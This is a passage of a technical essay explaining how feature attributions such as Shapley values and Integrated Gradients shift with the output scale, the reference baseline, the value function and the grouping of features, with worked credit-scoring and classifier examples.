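In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) derive formulas for the Shapley values of log-odds, probabilities and decisions in the same model. They assume two independent, normally distributed features, rescaled so that each has a mean of 0 and a coefficient of 1. The log-odds are then η = β₀ + x₁ + x₂, where β₀ is the intercept. The value function is the expected output given the known features.

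For log-odds, the attributions are simply x₁ and x₂. For the other two outputs, the value function can be written as

v(S) = Φ( (β₀ + sum of the known xᵢ) / √(λ + sum of the unknown features' variances) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the probability in a logistic model, λ is 8/π, which gives a close approximation. For a probit model, which uses Φ itself in place of the logistic curve, λ is 1 and the formula is exact. For a decision with a cut-off at η = 0, λ is 0. The variances in the denominator are important. On the log-odds scale only a feature's mean matters, but the attributions for probabilities and decisions also depend on how widely each feature varies in the population.

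Suppose the model now predicts repayment and the bank accepts applicants with log-odds of at least 0. The intercept is 1, and the features have standard deviations of 2 and 1. One applicant is exactly average on both features.

| Output | Base value | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Applicant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.64 | +0.07 | +0.02 | 0.73 |
| Decision (accept = 1) | 0.67 | +0.24 | +0.09 | 1 |

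The three outputs have different base values. The average log-odds are 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73, but the average probability in the population is 0.64 and the acceptance rate is 67 percent. Attributions for each output therefore explain a different gap between the model's output and its base value. For log-odds the gap is zero and both features receive zero, whereas both receive positive attributions for the probability and the decision.

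The signs can also conflict. If the applicant's first feature falls to −0.1, its attribution is −0.1 in log-odds but +0.05 in probability. Kumar and Chandran explain this by the reduction in uncertainty. Before the first feature is known, it could be very low, which would greatly reduce the chance of repayment, or very high, which would raise the chance by less because the curve flattens. Learning that the value is close to average rules out both extremes. This raises the expected probability because the low extreme had lowered it more than the high extreme had raised it.

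The most important feature can also change with the output. Let the intercept be 0 and x₁ be 1. Feature 2 has the larger attribution for the log-odds when x₂ exceeds 1, for the probability when x₂ exceeds about 1.36, and for the decision when x₂ exceeds 2. At x₂ = 1.6, feature 2 therefore contributes more to the probability, but feature 1 contributes more to the acceptance. Knowing only that x₁ is 1 makes acceptance fairly certain, because feature 2 varies little and is unlikely to reverse the outcome, while knowing only x₂ leaves more doubt because feature 1 varies widely.

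Kumar and Chandran simulated a million cases in each of several settings to see how common such conflicts are. The results below are for a mean log-odds of 1 and standard deviations of 2 and 1.

| Outputs compared | Signs differ | Most important feature differs |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds and probability | 10.7% | 5.5% |
| Probability and decision | 16.8% | 5.2% |
| Log-odds and decision | 23.9% | 10.8% |

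These rates depend on how much the log-odds vary. When the standard deviations were 0.02 and 0.01, log-odds and probability gave different signs in only 0.23 percent of cases, because the logistic curve is almost straight over such a short range. When they were 200 and 100, nearly all probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and probability and decision disagreed in only 0.3 percent of cases. The relative global importance of the features also changed with the output. In one setting, the first feature was 5 times as important as the second in log-odds but 6.4 times in probability. These percentages come from a model with two independent normal features, so they are not estimates for real credit models, but the same mechanism operates wherever a model's output is curved.

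### Why averaging over a background matters

These conflicts arise because the value function averages over a population, and they can occur even in a model with a single feature. Suppose the log-odds are η = 1 + x, and half of the background population has x = 2 while the other half has x = −2. An applicant with x = 0 has log-odds 2 below the first group's and 2 above the second's, so the average difference in log-odds is zero. The applicant's probability of 0.73 is 0.22 below the first group's 0.95 but 0.46 above the second group's 0.27, so the average difference in probability is +0.12.

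If a model is additive in log-odds and the attributions use a single baseline, converting the output from log-odds to probability cannot change the sign of a feature's Shapley value or the order of the features from most positive to most negative. The score with the features in S present is v(S) = g(η₀ + sum of aᵢ over the features in S), where η₀ is the baseline's log-odds, aᵢ is the attribution of feature i in log-odds and g is the non-decreasing function that converts log-odds to the chosen output. Adding a feature with a positive aᵢ never lowers the score, whichever features are already present, so its contributions cannot cancel when the Shapley value averages them. If aᵢ is greater than aⱼ, adding feature i to any set that contains neither gives at least as high a score as adding feature j, so the average preserves their order. Converting to a decision can make some attributions zero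 or equal, but it cannot reverse their signs or order.

Rankings by absolute size are less stable. Suppose the baseline has log-odds of −2 and three features contribute +2, −2.1 and −2 in log-odds. The second feature is the largest on this scale. The Shapley values in probability are +0.164, −0.136 and −0.130, which makes the first feature the largest. The signed order is the same on both scales, but a bar chart sorted by absolute size would have a different feature at the top.

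If the log-odds are a linear function of the features, switching the output from log-odds to probability multiplies every Integrated Gradients attribution by the same number, the total change in probability divided by the total change in log-odds. This is because, at each point on the path, the slope of the probability is the slope of the log-odds times p(1 − p), and this factor is the same for every feature. In the example, the attributions become +0.098, −0.103 and −0.098, so the second feature's is still the largest in magnitude. Deep SHAP makes the same proportional conversion when it passes attributions back from a probability to the log-odds behind it, using the rule in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021). But Deep SHAP repeats this for many baselines and averages the results. The conversion factor differs between baselines, so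 the conflicts that Kumar and Chandran describe can return.

### Logits in models with many classes

A model with more than two classes usually computes one logit z for each class and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, pₐ = exp(zₐ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change. The amount can depend on the input, so an explanation of a single logit can change even when all the probabilities stay the same.

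Suppose an image classifier has logits of 3x₁ for "cat" and 2x₂ for "dog", and both features are 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline. The attributions of the "cat" logit are 3 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. Adding 5x₂ to both logits changes them to 3x₁ + 5x₂ and 7x₂, but the model's probabilities stay the same for every input. The attributions of the "cat" logit are now 3 and 5, so feature 2 seems to be the main reason for "cat", even though increasing it makes "cat" less probable.

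*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, an image classification network, by altering it to add activations from one corner of its last pooling layer to every logit. The network's predictions and the heatmaps that explain its probabilities stay the same, but heatmaps that explain a logit are strongly distorted and tend to look alike whichever class the network predicts. Because the alteration was deliberate, the experiment does not show how large the shared part of the logits is in ordinary networks. However, the usual training loss for classifiers depends only on the probabilities, so it does not penalize a large shared part.

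The difference between two logits avoids the problem because anything added to both cancels out. In the example, the logit for "cat" minus the logit for "dog" is 3x₁ − 2x₂ in both versions, with attributions of 3 and −2. The difference also has a clear meaning, since it equals log(p_cat/p_dog), the log-odds of "cat" against "dog". *AutoTool* (2025), a paper on how language models choose tools, proves that two sets of logits give the same probabilities only if they differ by the same constant in every logit, so the probabilities determine the differences between logits but not their individual values.

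Some models apply another function to the logits before the softmax. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) gives the example of soft-capping, which limits the size of the logits with a hyperbolic tangent. Adding the same amount to all logits before the cap does change the probabilities, because the cap compresses large values more than small ones. In such a model, one should compute the differences from the capped logits, which go directly into the softmax.

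A logit difference requires the user to name an alternative. The features that explain why a network predicted "cat" rather than "dog" may not explain why it predicted "cat" rather than "car". The log-probability does not require this choice, and it does not change when the same constant is added to every logit, but it compares the class with all the others. Its gradient is the gradient of the chosen logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logits' gradients. An attribution of the log-probability therefore depends mostly on the alternatives to which the model assigns high probability.

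### An experiment with a language model

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested how much the choice of score matters. The experiment used the open language model OLMoE-1B-7B and the first 120 questions of a public question-answering dataset. For each token of the model's short answers, Nguyen computed Integrated Gradients for the token's logit, log-probability and probability, with an all-zeros baseline. Nguyen then compared how the three sets of attributions ranked the prompt's tokens, using rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

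| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The lowest agreement is between log-probability and probability, although each is an increasing function of the other. At any one point, their gradients differ only by the factor p, which does not affect the ranking. But Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path, and p changes along it. Attribution of the probability gives most weight to the parts of the path where the output token is likely, while attribution of the log-probability weights all parts equally. This makes no difference in a linear model, where the relative slopes are the same everywhere, but it can in a language model, where different input tokens can matter at different points on the path.

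Part of the disagreement may be numerical error in Integrated Gradients. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. As the input moves from the baseline to the actual prompt, the router may switch experts, which makes the score jump. Integrated Gradients adds up the score's gradients along this path, so it misses these jumps, and the attributions no longer sum to the total change in the score.

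Nguyen measured the gap on 60 of the questions, as a percentage of the change in the score. The median gap was 121 percent with 50 steps along the path and 47 percent with 200. When he kept the experts fixed at those chosen for the actual prompt, it fell to 37 percent with 50 steps and 17 percent with 200. Fixing the routing therefore reduced the gap but did not restore completeness. Even with changing experts, removing tokens in order of their attributions did better than removing them in random orders for 91 percent of the answer tokens. But attributions that miss the total by about half should not be read as shares of the score.

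An accept-or-reject decision is an extreme case of the same problem. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the cut-off, where it jumps, so Integrated Gradients assigns zero to every feature even when the decision changes from reject to accept. The Shapley value can still explain the decision because it compares outputs instead of using slopes.

Nguyen argues that an attribution for a language model has no fixed meaning until the user specifies five things: the score, what is held fixed, the output to explain, the process that generates it and which features can receive attribution. He calls this specification an attribution contract. His example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If the user asks what led the model to predict "noir", much of the credit goes to the French words it has just written, but if only the prompt can receive attribution, the credit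 goes to "black".

In the experiment, the model's own earlier output received 29 percent of the total absolute attribution and the question received 25 percent. Excluding that output from attribution changed the ranking of the prompt tokens about as much as changing the score did, with a rank correlation of 0.63. These results come from one method and mainly one model, with answers of at most 16 tokens. They show that the choice of score can substantially reorder the tokens, but not how much it typically does in other language models.

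### Which scale to choose

The main argument for log-odds is that logistic models are additive on this scale. Each feature's attribution depends only on its own value and the reference, and every interaction on this scale comes from the model's own terms. This is a considerable advantage for someone who wants to know what a model computes. But a change in log-odds does not correspond to a fixed change in anything people count. Raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.91 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 0.9999 to 0.99999.

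Log-odds are also hard to read, because a coefficient doesn't show the change in risk until it is converted to a probability. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, whose predicted risk is 10 percent, and Bob, whose risk is 25 percent. A feature has a coefficient of 1.61, so one more unit multiplies the odds by 5. This raises Alice's odds from 0.11 to 0.56 and her risk to 36 percent. Bob's risk rises to 62.5 percent, above the 50 percent threshold for "high risk".

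Dervovic and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and practitioners at JP Morgan to test whether experts do better. The 36 participants whose answers they analysed saw the coefficients of small logistic models and of linear approximations to them, and predicted how the output would change when one feature changed. They were right more often with the linear version. The advantage was small for the direction of the change (95 percent confidence interval 3 to 16 percentage points) and larger for its size (23 to 50 points).

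The participants did not know what kind of model they were looking at, so they could not know to calculate the answer as someone can for a logistic model, as in Alice's case. The survey also tested coefficients, not attributions for single predictions. It is therefore good evidence that people cannot judge changes in probability by looking at log-odds coefficients, but it does not show that trained users would misread a SHAP chart in log-odds.

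The linear approximation in the study is a proposed compromise that replaces the logistic curve with a straight line, p ≈ 0.5 + η/5.2, and sets any result below 0 or above 1 to that limit. A coefficient of 1.61 then adds 0.31 to both Alice's and Bob's risk. On the credit datasets that Dervovic and colleagues tested, the approximation ranked borrowers almost as well as the original models. But it turns risks below about 7 percent into 0 and risks above about 93 percent into 1, which is a serious loss for a lender whose borrowers mostly have low risks. In the first example, the four probabilities become 0, 0.115, 0.115 and 0.5, so the interaction is still 0.27, now because of the lower limit.

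Attributing the probability is useful because differences in probability correspond to numbers of people. Among 1,000 borrowers of each type in the first example, the model predicts 18 defaults with neither feature, 119 with one and 500 with both. A missed payment therefore adds about 100 predicted defaults per 1,000 people who kept their jobs and about 380 per 1,000 who lost them. The effect in log-odds is 2 for both groups, but a bank that sets aside money for losses needs the numbers of defaults. Chen and colleagues add that non-technical collaborators often find probabilities easier to understand. The disadvantage is that each feature's attribution depends on the other features, because the curve that converts log-odds to probability itself produces interactions.

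For accept-or-reject models, Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining the decision. This suits rejected applicants, who want to know why they were refused, not why their risk was somewhat above average. In the United States, the law requires lenders to give such reasons, up to four for each refusal, as Dervovic, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) note in *Rethinking Log Odds*. But attributions of a decision jump at the cut-off. In Kumar and Chandran's model with an intercept of 0, suppose two applicants both have x₁ = 1, but one has x₂ = −0.99 and the other has x₂ = −1.01. The bank accepts the first, with attributions of +0.52 and −0.02, and rejects the second, with attributions of +0.02 and −0.52. The applicants are practically identical, yet a strong first feature appears to explain the acceptance and a weak second feature the rejection. Explaining the log-odds relative to the cut-off would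 show that both applicants were borderline.

Someone who monitors a model may prefer to explain its loss, the size of its error on each case. Chen and colleagues tested this with a model that predicts deaths from health survey data. They changed body weight from kilograms to pounds in some of the later survey years and left the model unchanged. The attributions of the predictions kept roughly the same shape as in the training data, so the mistake was easy to miss. The attributions of the loss showed that the inflated weights were causing errors for people who had died. For people who had survived, the mistake was still hard to see, because the model predicts a lower risk of death at higher weights and the inflated values made its correct predictions more confident.

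The choice of output can also distort comparisons between attribution methods, as can the choice of whether to take absolute values (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024, *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*). A heatmap that explains a logit may differ from one that explains a probability, even if the same method produced both.

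## How does the point of comparison change the numbers?

Attributions divide the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score among the features. With a single baseline, a feature that has the same value in both the input and the baseline gets zero, however strongly the model depends on it. The choice of baseline can therefore change which feature looks most important and whether a feature seems to have raised or lowered the score.

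Suppose a lender computes a credit score in points:

score = 300 + 4 × income − 50 × missed payments + 10 × years in job,

with income in thousands of dollars. An applicant earns 50,000 dollars, has missed one payment and has worked in the same job for two years, which gives 470 points. The table explains this score against three references: an input of all zeros, the average applicant (60,000 dollars, 0.5 missed payments, 5 years) and another customer, Maria (45,000 dollars, no missed payments, 12 years).

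| Reference | Its score | Income | Missed payments | Years in job | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 300 | +200 | −50 | +20 | +170 |
| Average applicant | 565 | −40 | −25 | −30 | −95 |
| Maria | 600 | +20 | −50 | −100 | −130 |

With the zero baseline, the attributions explain why the applicant scored 470 rather than 300, the score of someone with no income, no job history and no missed payments. Few people would ask that. With the average applicant as the baseline, they explain why he scored 95 points below average, and income is the largest reason. With Maria as the baseline, they explain why she scored 130 points more than he did although she earns less, and the main reason is her time in the job. The model and the applicant are the same in all three rows, but income counts against him in the comparison with the average applicant and for him in the other two.

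Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, recommend choosing the reference to fit the question. For example, a student who wants to know why an essay received a B+ should see it compared with essays that received an A−, not with all essays. Kumar and colleagues cite social science research that found that people explain why one event happened rather than another. They doubt that the average prediction is a natural alternative, because there may be no case that receives it, as when every decision is 0 or 1.

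Merrick and Taly tried a narrower reference group on a model that predicts loan defaults. The model gave one rejected applicant a risk of 0.28, compared with an average of 0.14 for all applicants. The attributions of credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio all rounded to zero when the reference group was all applicants. They were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when it was accepted applicants only, whose average risk was 0.05. The number of recently opened accounts was the main reason in both cases, at 0.10 and 0.11, but the narrower group added three smaller reasons that someone asking about the rejection would want to know.

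A baseline can also share some of the applicant's features. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest giving it the applicant's age and other fixed characteristics. Those features then receive zero attribution, and the whole difference in the model's output is attributed to features the applicant can change.

With a marginal value function, a Shapley value is an average over comparisons with each input in the background, so large positive and negative values can cancel. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a certain hour. The hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3, but it had the largest attribution of any feature in more than 60 percent of the individual comparisons. With 100 randomly chosen background inputs, the 95 percent confidence interval for that average ran from −36 to 15, so its sign was uncertain.

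An unrealistic background can dominate the result. In a model of whether people earn more than 50,000 dollars a year, Merrick and Taly explained the prediction for someone with no capital gains, like over 90 percent of the people in the data. Capital gain had an attribution of −0.03 when they compared this person with real people. The attribution was −0.79 when they used artificial people whose values were drawn evenly from the whole possible range, because nearly all of them had capital gains. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* warns that attributions may change significantly with the baseline, and suggests combining a black and a white baseline for images.

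### Marginal and conditional value functions

The marginal value function fills in absent features without regard to the known ones, while the conditional one uses only cases that share the known values:

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here x_S stands for the known values, X_rest for the randomly drawn remaining features, and E for the average. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional one "observational". The two versions are equal when the features are independent.

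Take the model f = 3a + b at a = 1 and b = 1, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The score is 4 and the average score is 0. With the marginal value function, setting a to 1 raises the expected score by 3 and setting b to 1 raises it by 1, in either order, so the attributions are 3 and 1.

With the conditional value function, learning that a = 1 also raises the expected value of b to 0.8, so v(a) = 3 + 0.8 = 3.8. Learning that b = 1 raises the expected value of a to 0.8, so v(b) = 3 × 0.8 + 1 = 3.4. Averaging over the two orders gives

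φ(a) = ½ × [3.8 + (4 − 3.4)] = 2.2

φ(b) = ½ × [3.4 + (4 − 3.8)] = 1.8.

The correlation has moved 0.8 points of credit from a to b. If the model were f = 3a, which does not use b, b would still receive 1.2 of the 3 points. Correlation can also push the attributions further apart. At a = 1 and b = −1, an unusual combination in these data, the conditional attributions for 3a + b are 4.6 and −2.6, compared with marginal attributions of 3 and −1.

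*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that both value functions are legitimate. Marginal values are true to the model because they credit only the inputs it uses. Conditional values also credit features that carry information about those inputs, which makes them true to the data.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend the marginal version in all cases. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. Real characteristics may influence one another, but changing one input number leaves the others unchanged. The expected output after such a change equals the marginal expectation, which can be computed without knowing about causes in the outside world. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional version and used the marginal one as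 an approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the approximation was right and that attempts to improve it were a mistake.

Merrick and Taly use the example of a moving company's hiring models to show why the point of comparison matters. Ninety percent of the applicants are men. Half of all applicants lift well, and all of those are men. One model recommends every man, and another recommends only men who lift well. Both give a score of 1 to a man who lifts well.

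| How absent features are filled in | "Men only": male | "Men only": lifting | "Men who lift well": male | "Men who lift well": lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Marginal | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| All values equally likely | 0.50 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The conditional values for the "men only" model hide its discrimination by giving half the credit to lifting, which the model ignores. The marginal values can also mislead. The other model requires both features equally, yet being male receives only 0.05, because most applicants are male and the feature rarely makes a difference. Janzing and colleagues find such results reasonable, since an unusual value does more to move a score away from the average. For detecting discrimination, it is better to compare the man with a woman who lifts equally well, which gives being male the full 1.

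The case for conditional values is strongest when features are redundant. Suppose the house data include floor area in both square metres and square feet. For the house with 20 square metres more than average, all three rules below add the same 60,000 dollars.

| Model's rule for area | Marginal: m² | Marginal: ft² | Conditional: m² | Conditional: ft² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 per m² | +60,000 | 0 | +30,000 | +30,000 |
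| 1,500 per m² and 139 per ft² | +30,000 | +30,000 | +30,000 | +30,000 |
| 6,000 per m² minus 279 per ft² | +120,000 | −60,000 | +30,000 | +30,000 |

The rules give the same price for every real house, and which one a model learns may depend on details of the training. They differ only for impossible houses whose two areas do not match, and the marginal value function uses such houses. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional Shapley values, objects that a model's output for implausible inputs has little practical relevance. *InstaSHAP* (2025) criticises marginal values for putting too much weight on a model's algebra and too little on the statistics of the data. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack in which a model discriminates against real people but behaves differently on the artificial inputs that the SHAP software creates, so its attributions look fair.

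Chen and colleagues tested both value functions on a loan model. They set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, in order of attribution, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed because the model was linear in log-odds. In such a model, a feature's marginal attribution is by definition how much the log-odds fall when that feature is set to its average.

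Their other experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional values identified more of the 40 genes than marginal ones, because they spread credit over each group. But marginal values did about as well when they used an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated genes. The elastic net took seconds to fit, whereas preparing the conditional values took six hours.

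Conditional values have other drawbacks. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the conditional distribution is usually unknown, so software has to approximate it. The simplest approach is to average over the training cases that match the known values, but Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can fail badly. If every value of the explained case is unique in the data, knowing any one feature identifies the case, so all features get equal credit. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data produced this result in a diabetes model that used only three of ten features. Averaging over similar cases instead of exact matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how similar the cases must be.

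Even an exact conditional value can have a misleading sign. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the model 100x + y with three equally likely inputs, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y from 0 to 1 while x stays at 1 increases the score by 1, but y's attribution falls from +16.1 to −7.9. In these data, x is always 1 when y = 0, so learning that y = 0 raises the expected score.

The dispute over features that a model does not use is partly about what an auditor wants to find. Chen and colleagues trained a model of mortality on four features, including waist circumference but not body mass index. Body mass index still received conditional credit because it correlates with the features the model used. They suggest that this could expose a model that relies on substitutes for a sensitive characteristic, though they admit that ordinary correlation analysis could do so too. Sundararajan and Najmi warn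 instead that an auditor may wrongly conclude that a model uses a characteristic its developers left out.

*Shapley Explanations*, a later review of the debate, replies to Janzing and colleagues that some users ask about the world rather than the model. Marginal values suit the question "What if I resubmit my application with a higher income?" because it is about the model. "What if I earn more?" is about the world, where someone who earns more may also save more, and the model uses both figures. Conditional values do not settle this second question either, since income and savings could be correlated for reasons other than income affecting savings. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) therefore uses knowledge of what causes what, and splits a feature's effect into a direct part and a part that works through other features. This comes closest to answering the second question, but only if someone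 can supply the causal relationships.

There is little evidence that either choice improves people's decisions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight definitions of the Shapley value, including some that use zero or average baselines and marginal or conditional backgrounds. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases with and without explanations. None of the definitions made them more accurate, but explanations made them more confident.

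Readers cannot tell from the name "SHAP" which version a paper used. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal version as dominant, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, from the same month, calls the conditional one standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of the widely used TreeSHAP software use the marginal version by default. TreeSHAP can also estimate conditional averages from the training cases in each branch of a tree. Kumar and colleagues note that this option cannot credit features the trees do not use, because the trees contain no information about them.

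### How the division into features matters

Attributions also depend on what counts as one feature. In the model f = ab at a = 1 and b = 1, where a and b are independent with mean zero, knowing only one of them leaves the expected score at zero, and knowing both raises it to 1. The feature added second therefore gets the whole 1, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 1/2.

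If we add a column c that is an exact copy of b, the score under the conditional value function rises to 1 as soon as a and either b or c are known. Feature a comes first in two of the six possible orders and adds nothing there. In the other four, b or c is already known, so a adds 1, and its attribution rises to 4/6 = 2/3. Feature b adds 1 only in the order a, b, c, so it receives 1/6, and c likewise receives 1/6.

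Adding a second copy of *b* adds no information and changes no prediction, but *a* now receives four times the attribution of each copy, where *a* and *b* previously received equal amounts. With *k* copies of *b* in total, *a* receives *k*/(*k* + 1) of the total attribution, or 90 percent with nine copies. Kumar and colleagues, who derived the general formulas, conclude that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could disagree because one includes a redundant column as a feature.

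The shift comes from the interaction between a and b. In the additive model 3a + b with independent features, adding a copy of b would split b's credit of 1 into two halves and leave a's credit of 3 unchanged. In the product, the two copies together receive only 1/3, less than b received alone. Adding up the attributions of related columns therefore does not give the attribution they would receive as a single feature. Treating b and c as one feature from the start gives that attribution, which is 1/2 for the pair, with 1/2 for a.

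One proposed remedy is to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If b causes c, then c must come after b and receives zero. The permitted orders are a-b-c, b-a-c and b-c-a. If they count equally, a still receives 2/3, because it adds 1 in two of the three. Kumar and colleagues say that a and b return to their original values, but that does not follow under equal weighting.

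Marginal values avoid this problem if the model ignores the copy, because a and b keep 1/2 each and c gets zero. If the model instead uses the average of b and c, b and c get 1/4 each. Feature a then looks twice as important as b, although the predictions on real data are the same. Such choices are common. For example, a hospital may record one condition in several columns, and a language model may split one word into several tokens while keeping another whole.

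### When magnitudes can be compared

Within a single prediction, one can compare the attributions of two features if they share a unit, a reference and a value function. The comparison shows which feature has the larger share of the difference from the reference, given this list of features, but not which feature the model depends on more. Kumar and colleagues point out that for the product ab with independent, zero-mean features, each feature gets half the score whatever its value. At a = 10 and b = 0.1, for example, each attribution is 1/2. If the reference had other means, part of the same score would count as separate effects instead of interaction, and the split could change.

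A small attribution is also weak evidence that a feature does not matter. *Regional Explanations* (2026) warns that a feature can influence a prediction and still have a Shapley value near zero, because its contributions to different sets of features cancel. For example, if a score is 1 only when exactly one of two features is present, both features get a value of zero when both are present. Shapley residuals are one way to measure what these single values leave out.

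Comparing two people's attributions requires the same model and the same reference for both. Income contributes −40 points to the applicant's credit score and −60 to Maria's when the reference is the average applicant. The 20-point difference would be the same with any other shared reference because the model is linear. In a model with interactions, two people with equal incomes can have different attributions for income because their other features differ. The attributions are not comparable if each person has a different reference, such as one that matches their age.

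The same applies to comparisons over time. If a bank updates its background data every month and average income rises from 60,000 to 65,000 dollars, the applicant's attribution for income falls from −40 to −60. Someone who monitors the attributions might think the model now penalises low incomes more heavily, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

Comparing attributions between models requires the same output scale, reference cases, features and value function. Suppose another bank uses the same formula, but its customers earn 80,000 dollars on average. If each bank explains scores against its own customers, the applicant's income contributes −40 points at the first bank and −120 at the second. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report such assumptions with their attributions, because readers otherwise cannot tell whether a difference comes from the models or from the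 references.

The two value functions support different conclusions even when everything else matches. Conditional attributions depend only on predictions for inputs that can occur in the data, so if they differ between two models, the models must give different predictions for some realistic case. Marginal attributions can differ even between models that give the same predictions for every realistic case, such as the three rules for floor area. But if a feature has a nonzero marginal attribution, changing that feature alone must change the model's output for some combination of the other inputs. A nonzero conditional attribution does not guarantee this.

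## What happens to an interaction when credit goes to single features?

After fixing the unit, the output and the reference, we still have to choose how to credit an interaction to single features. In the lakeside example, the plot alone adds 60,000 dollars and the boathouse alone adds 10,000, but together they add 100,000. A method that reports one number per feature needs a rule for allocating the other 30,000.

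### Dividends and the equal split

Game theorists call such a remainder a Harsanyi dividend, after John Harsanyi. The dividend of a set of features is the part of the value function that appears only when all of them are present. To find it, take v(S) and subtract v(none) and the dividends of all smaller sets within S. Written out in full, this is

Δ(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T),

where the sum runs over every set T contained in S, including the empty set and S itself. For a single feature, the dividend is what the feature adds to the reference. For a pair, it is the double difference from the first section. The dividends of all non-empty sets add up to the score minus its value at the reference, so they account for everything that the attributions have to divide.

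The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its set:

φᵢ = Σ Δ(S) / |S|, summed over all sets S that contain i.

Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, trace this result to Harsanyi's work of 1963. When features are added one at a time, a set's dividend appears only when its last member is added, so that member is credited with all of it. Each member comes last in equally many orders, so averaging over all orders gives each an equal share. The lakeside plot gets 60,000 + 15,000 = 75,000 dollars and the boathouse gets 10,000 + 15,000 = 25,000, the same values as before.

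The interaction is included in these totals, but nobody can recover it from them. Three different models produce the same pair of attributions:

| Lakeside plot alone | Boathouse alone | Dividend of the pair | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | 25,000 | 0 | 75,000 and 25,000 |
| 60,000 | 10,000 | +30,000 | 75,000 and 25,000 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | −50,000 | 75,000 and 25,000 |

In the first model the two features do not interact, in the second they reinforce each other, and in the third they partly duplicate each other. The loss grows with the number of features. A model with 20 features has 1,048,575 dividends but only 20 Shapley values. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that one cannot assess synergies or redundancies from individual Shapley values. Interaction indices avoid some of this loss by assigning separate values to sets of features.

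### Two models with the same attributions

Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, apply the Shapley value to the two formulas that the first section contrasted:

f₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃

f₂ = x₁ + 2x₂x₃

Both models give 3 at the input (1, 1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0, 0). The first model has a dividend of 1 for each feature. The second has a dividend of 1 for x₁, 2 for the pair x₂ and x₃, and 0 for every other subset. The Shapley value splits the pair's dividend equally between x₂ and x₃, so all three features have a Shapley value of 1 in both models.

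Integrated Gradients gives the same answer. In the second model, the slope for x₂ is 2x₃, which rises from 0 to 2 along the straight line and averages 1.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, both models | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients, both models | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient at the input, f₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient at the input, f₂ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The two complete methods agree here for a general reason. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, prove that they agree on any product of distinct features, and therefore on any weighted sum of such products. To find one feature's average slope, they expand the product of the other features along the straight line and integrate each term. A term in which k of the other features have their actual values, and the rest their baseline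 values, gets the weight

∫₀¹ αᵏ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ dα = k!(n − 1 − k)!/n!,

which is exactly the weight that the Shapley formula gives to a set of k features. Someone who checks SHAP against Integrated Gradients may thus find perfect agreement and still not notice the interaction.

The gradient does distinguish the two models. Raising x₂ from 1 to 1.1 adds 0.1 to the first score and 0.2 to the second. But the gradient does not reveal the interaction either, because the additive model x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ has the same gradient as f₂ at this point. To tell this additive model from f₂, one would have to compute the gradient at a second input or compare several values of v(S).

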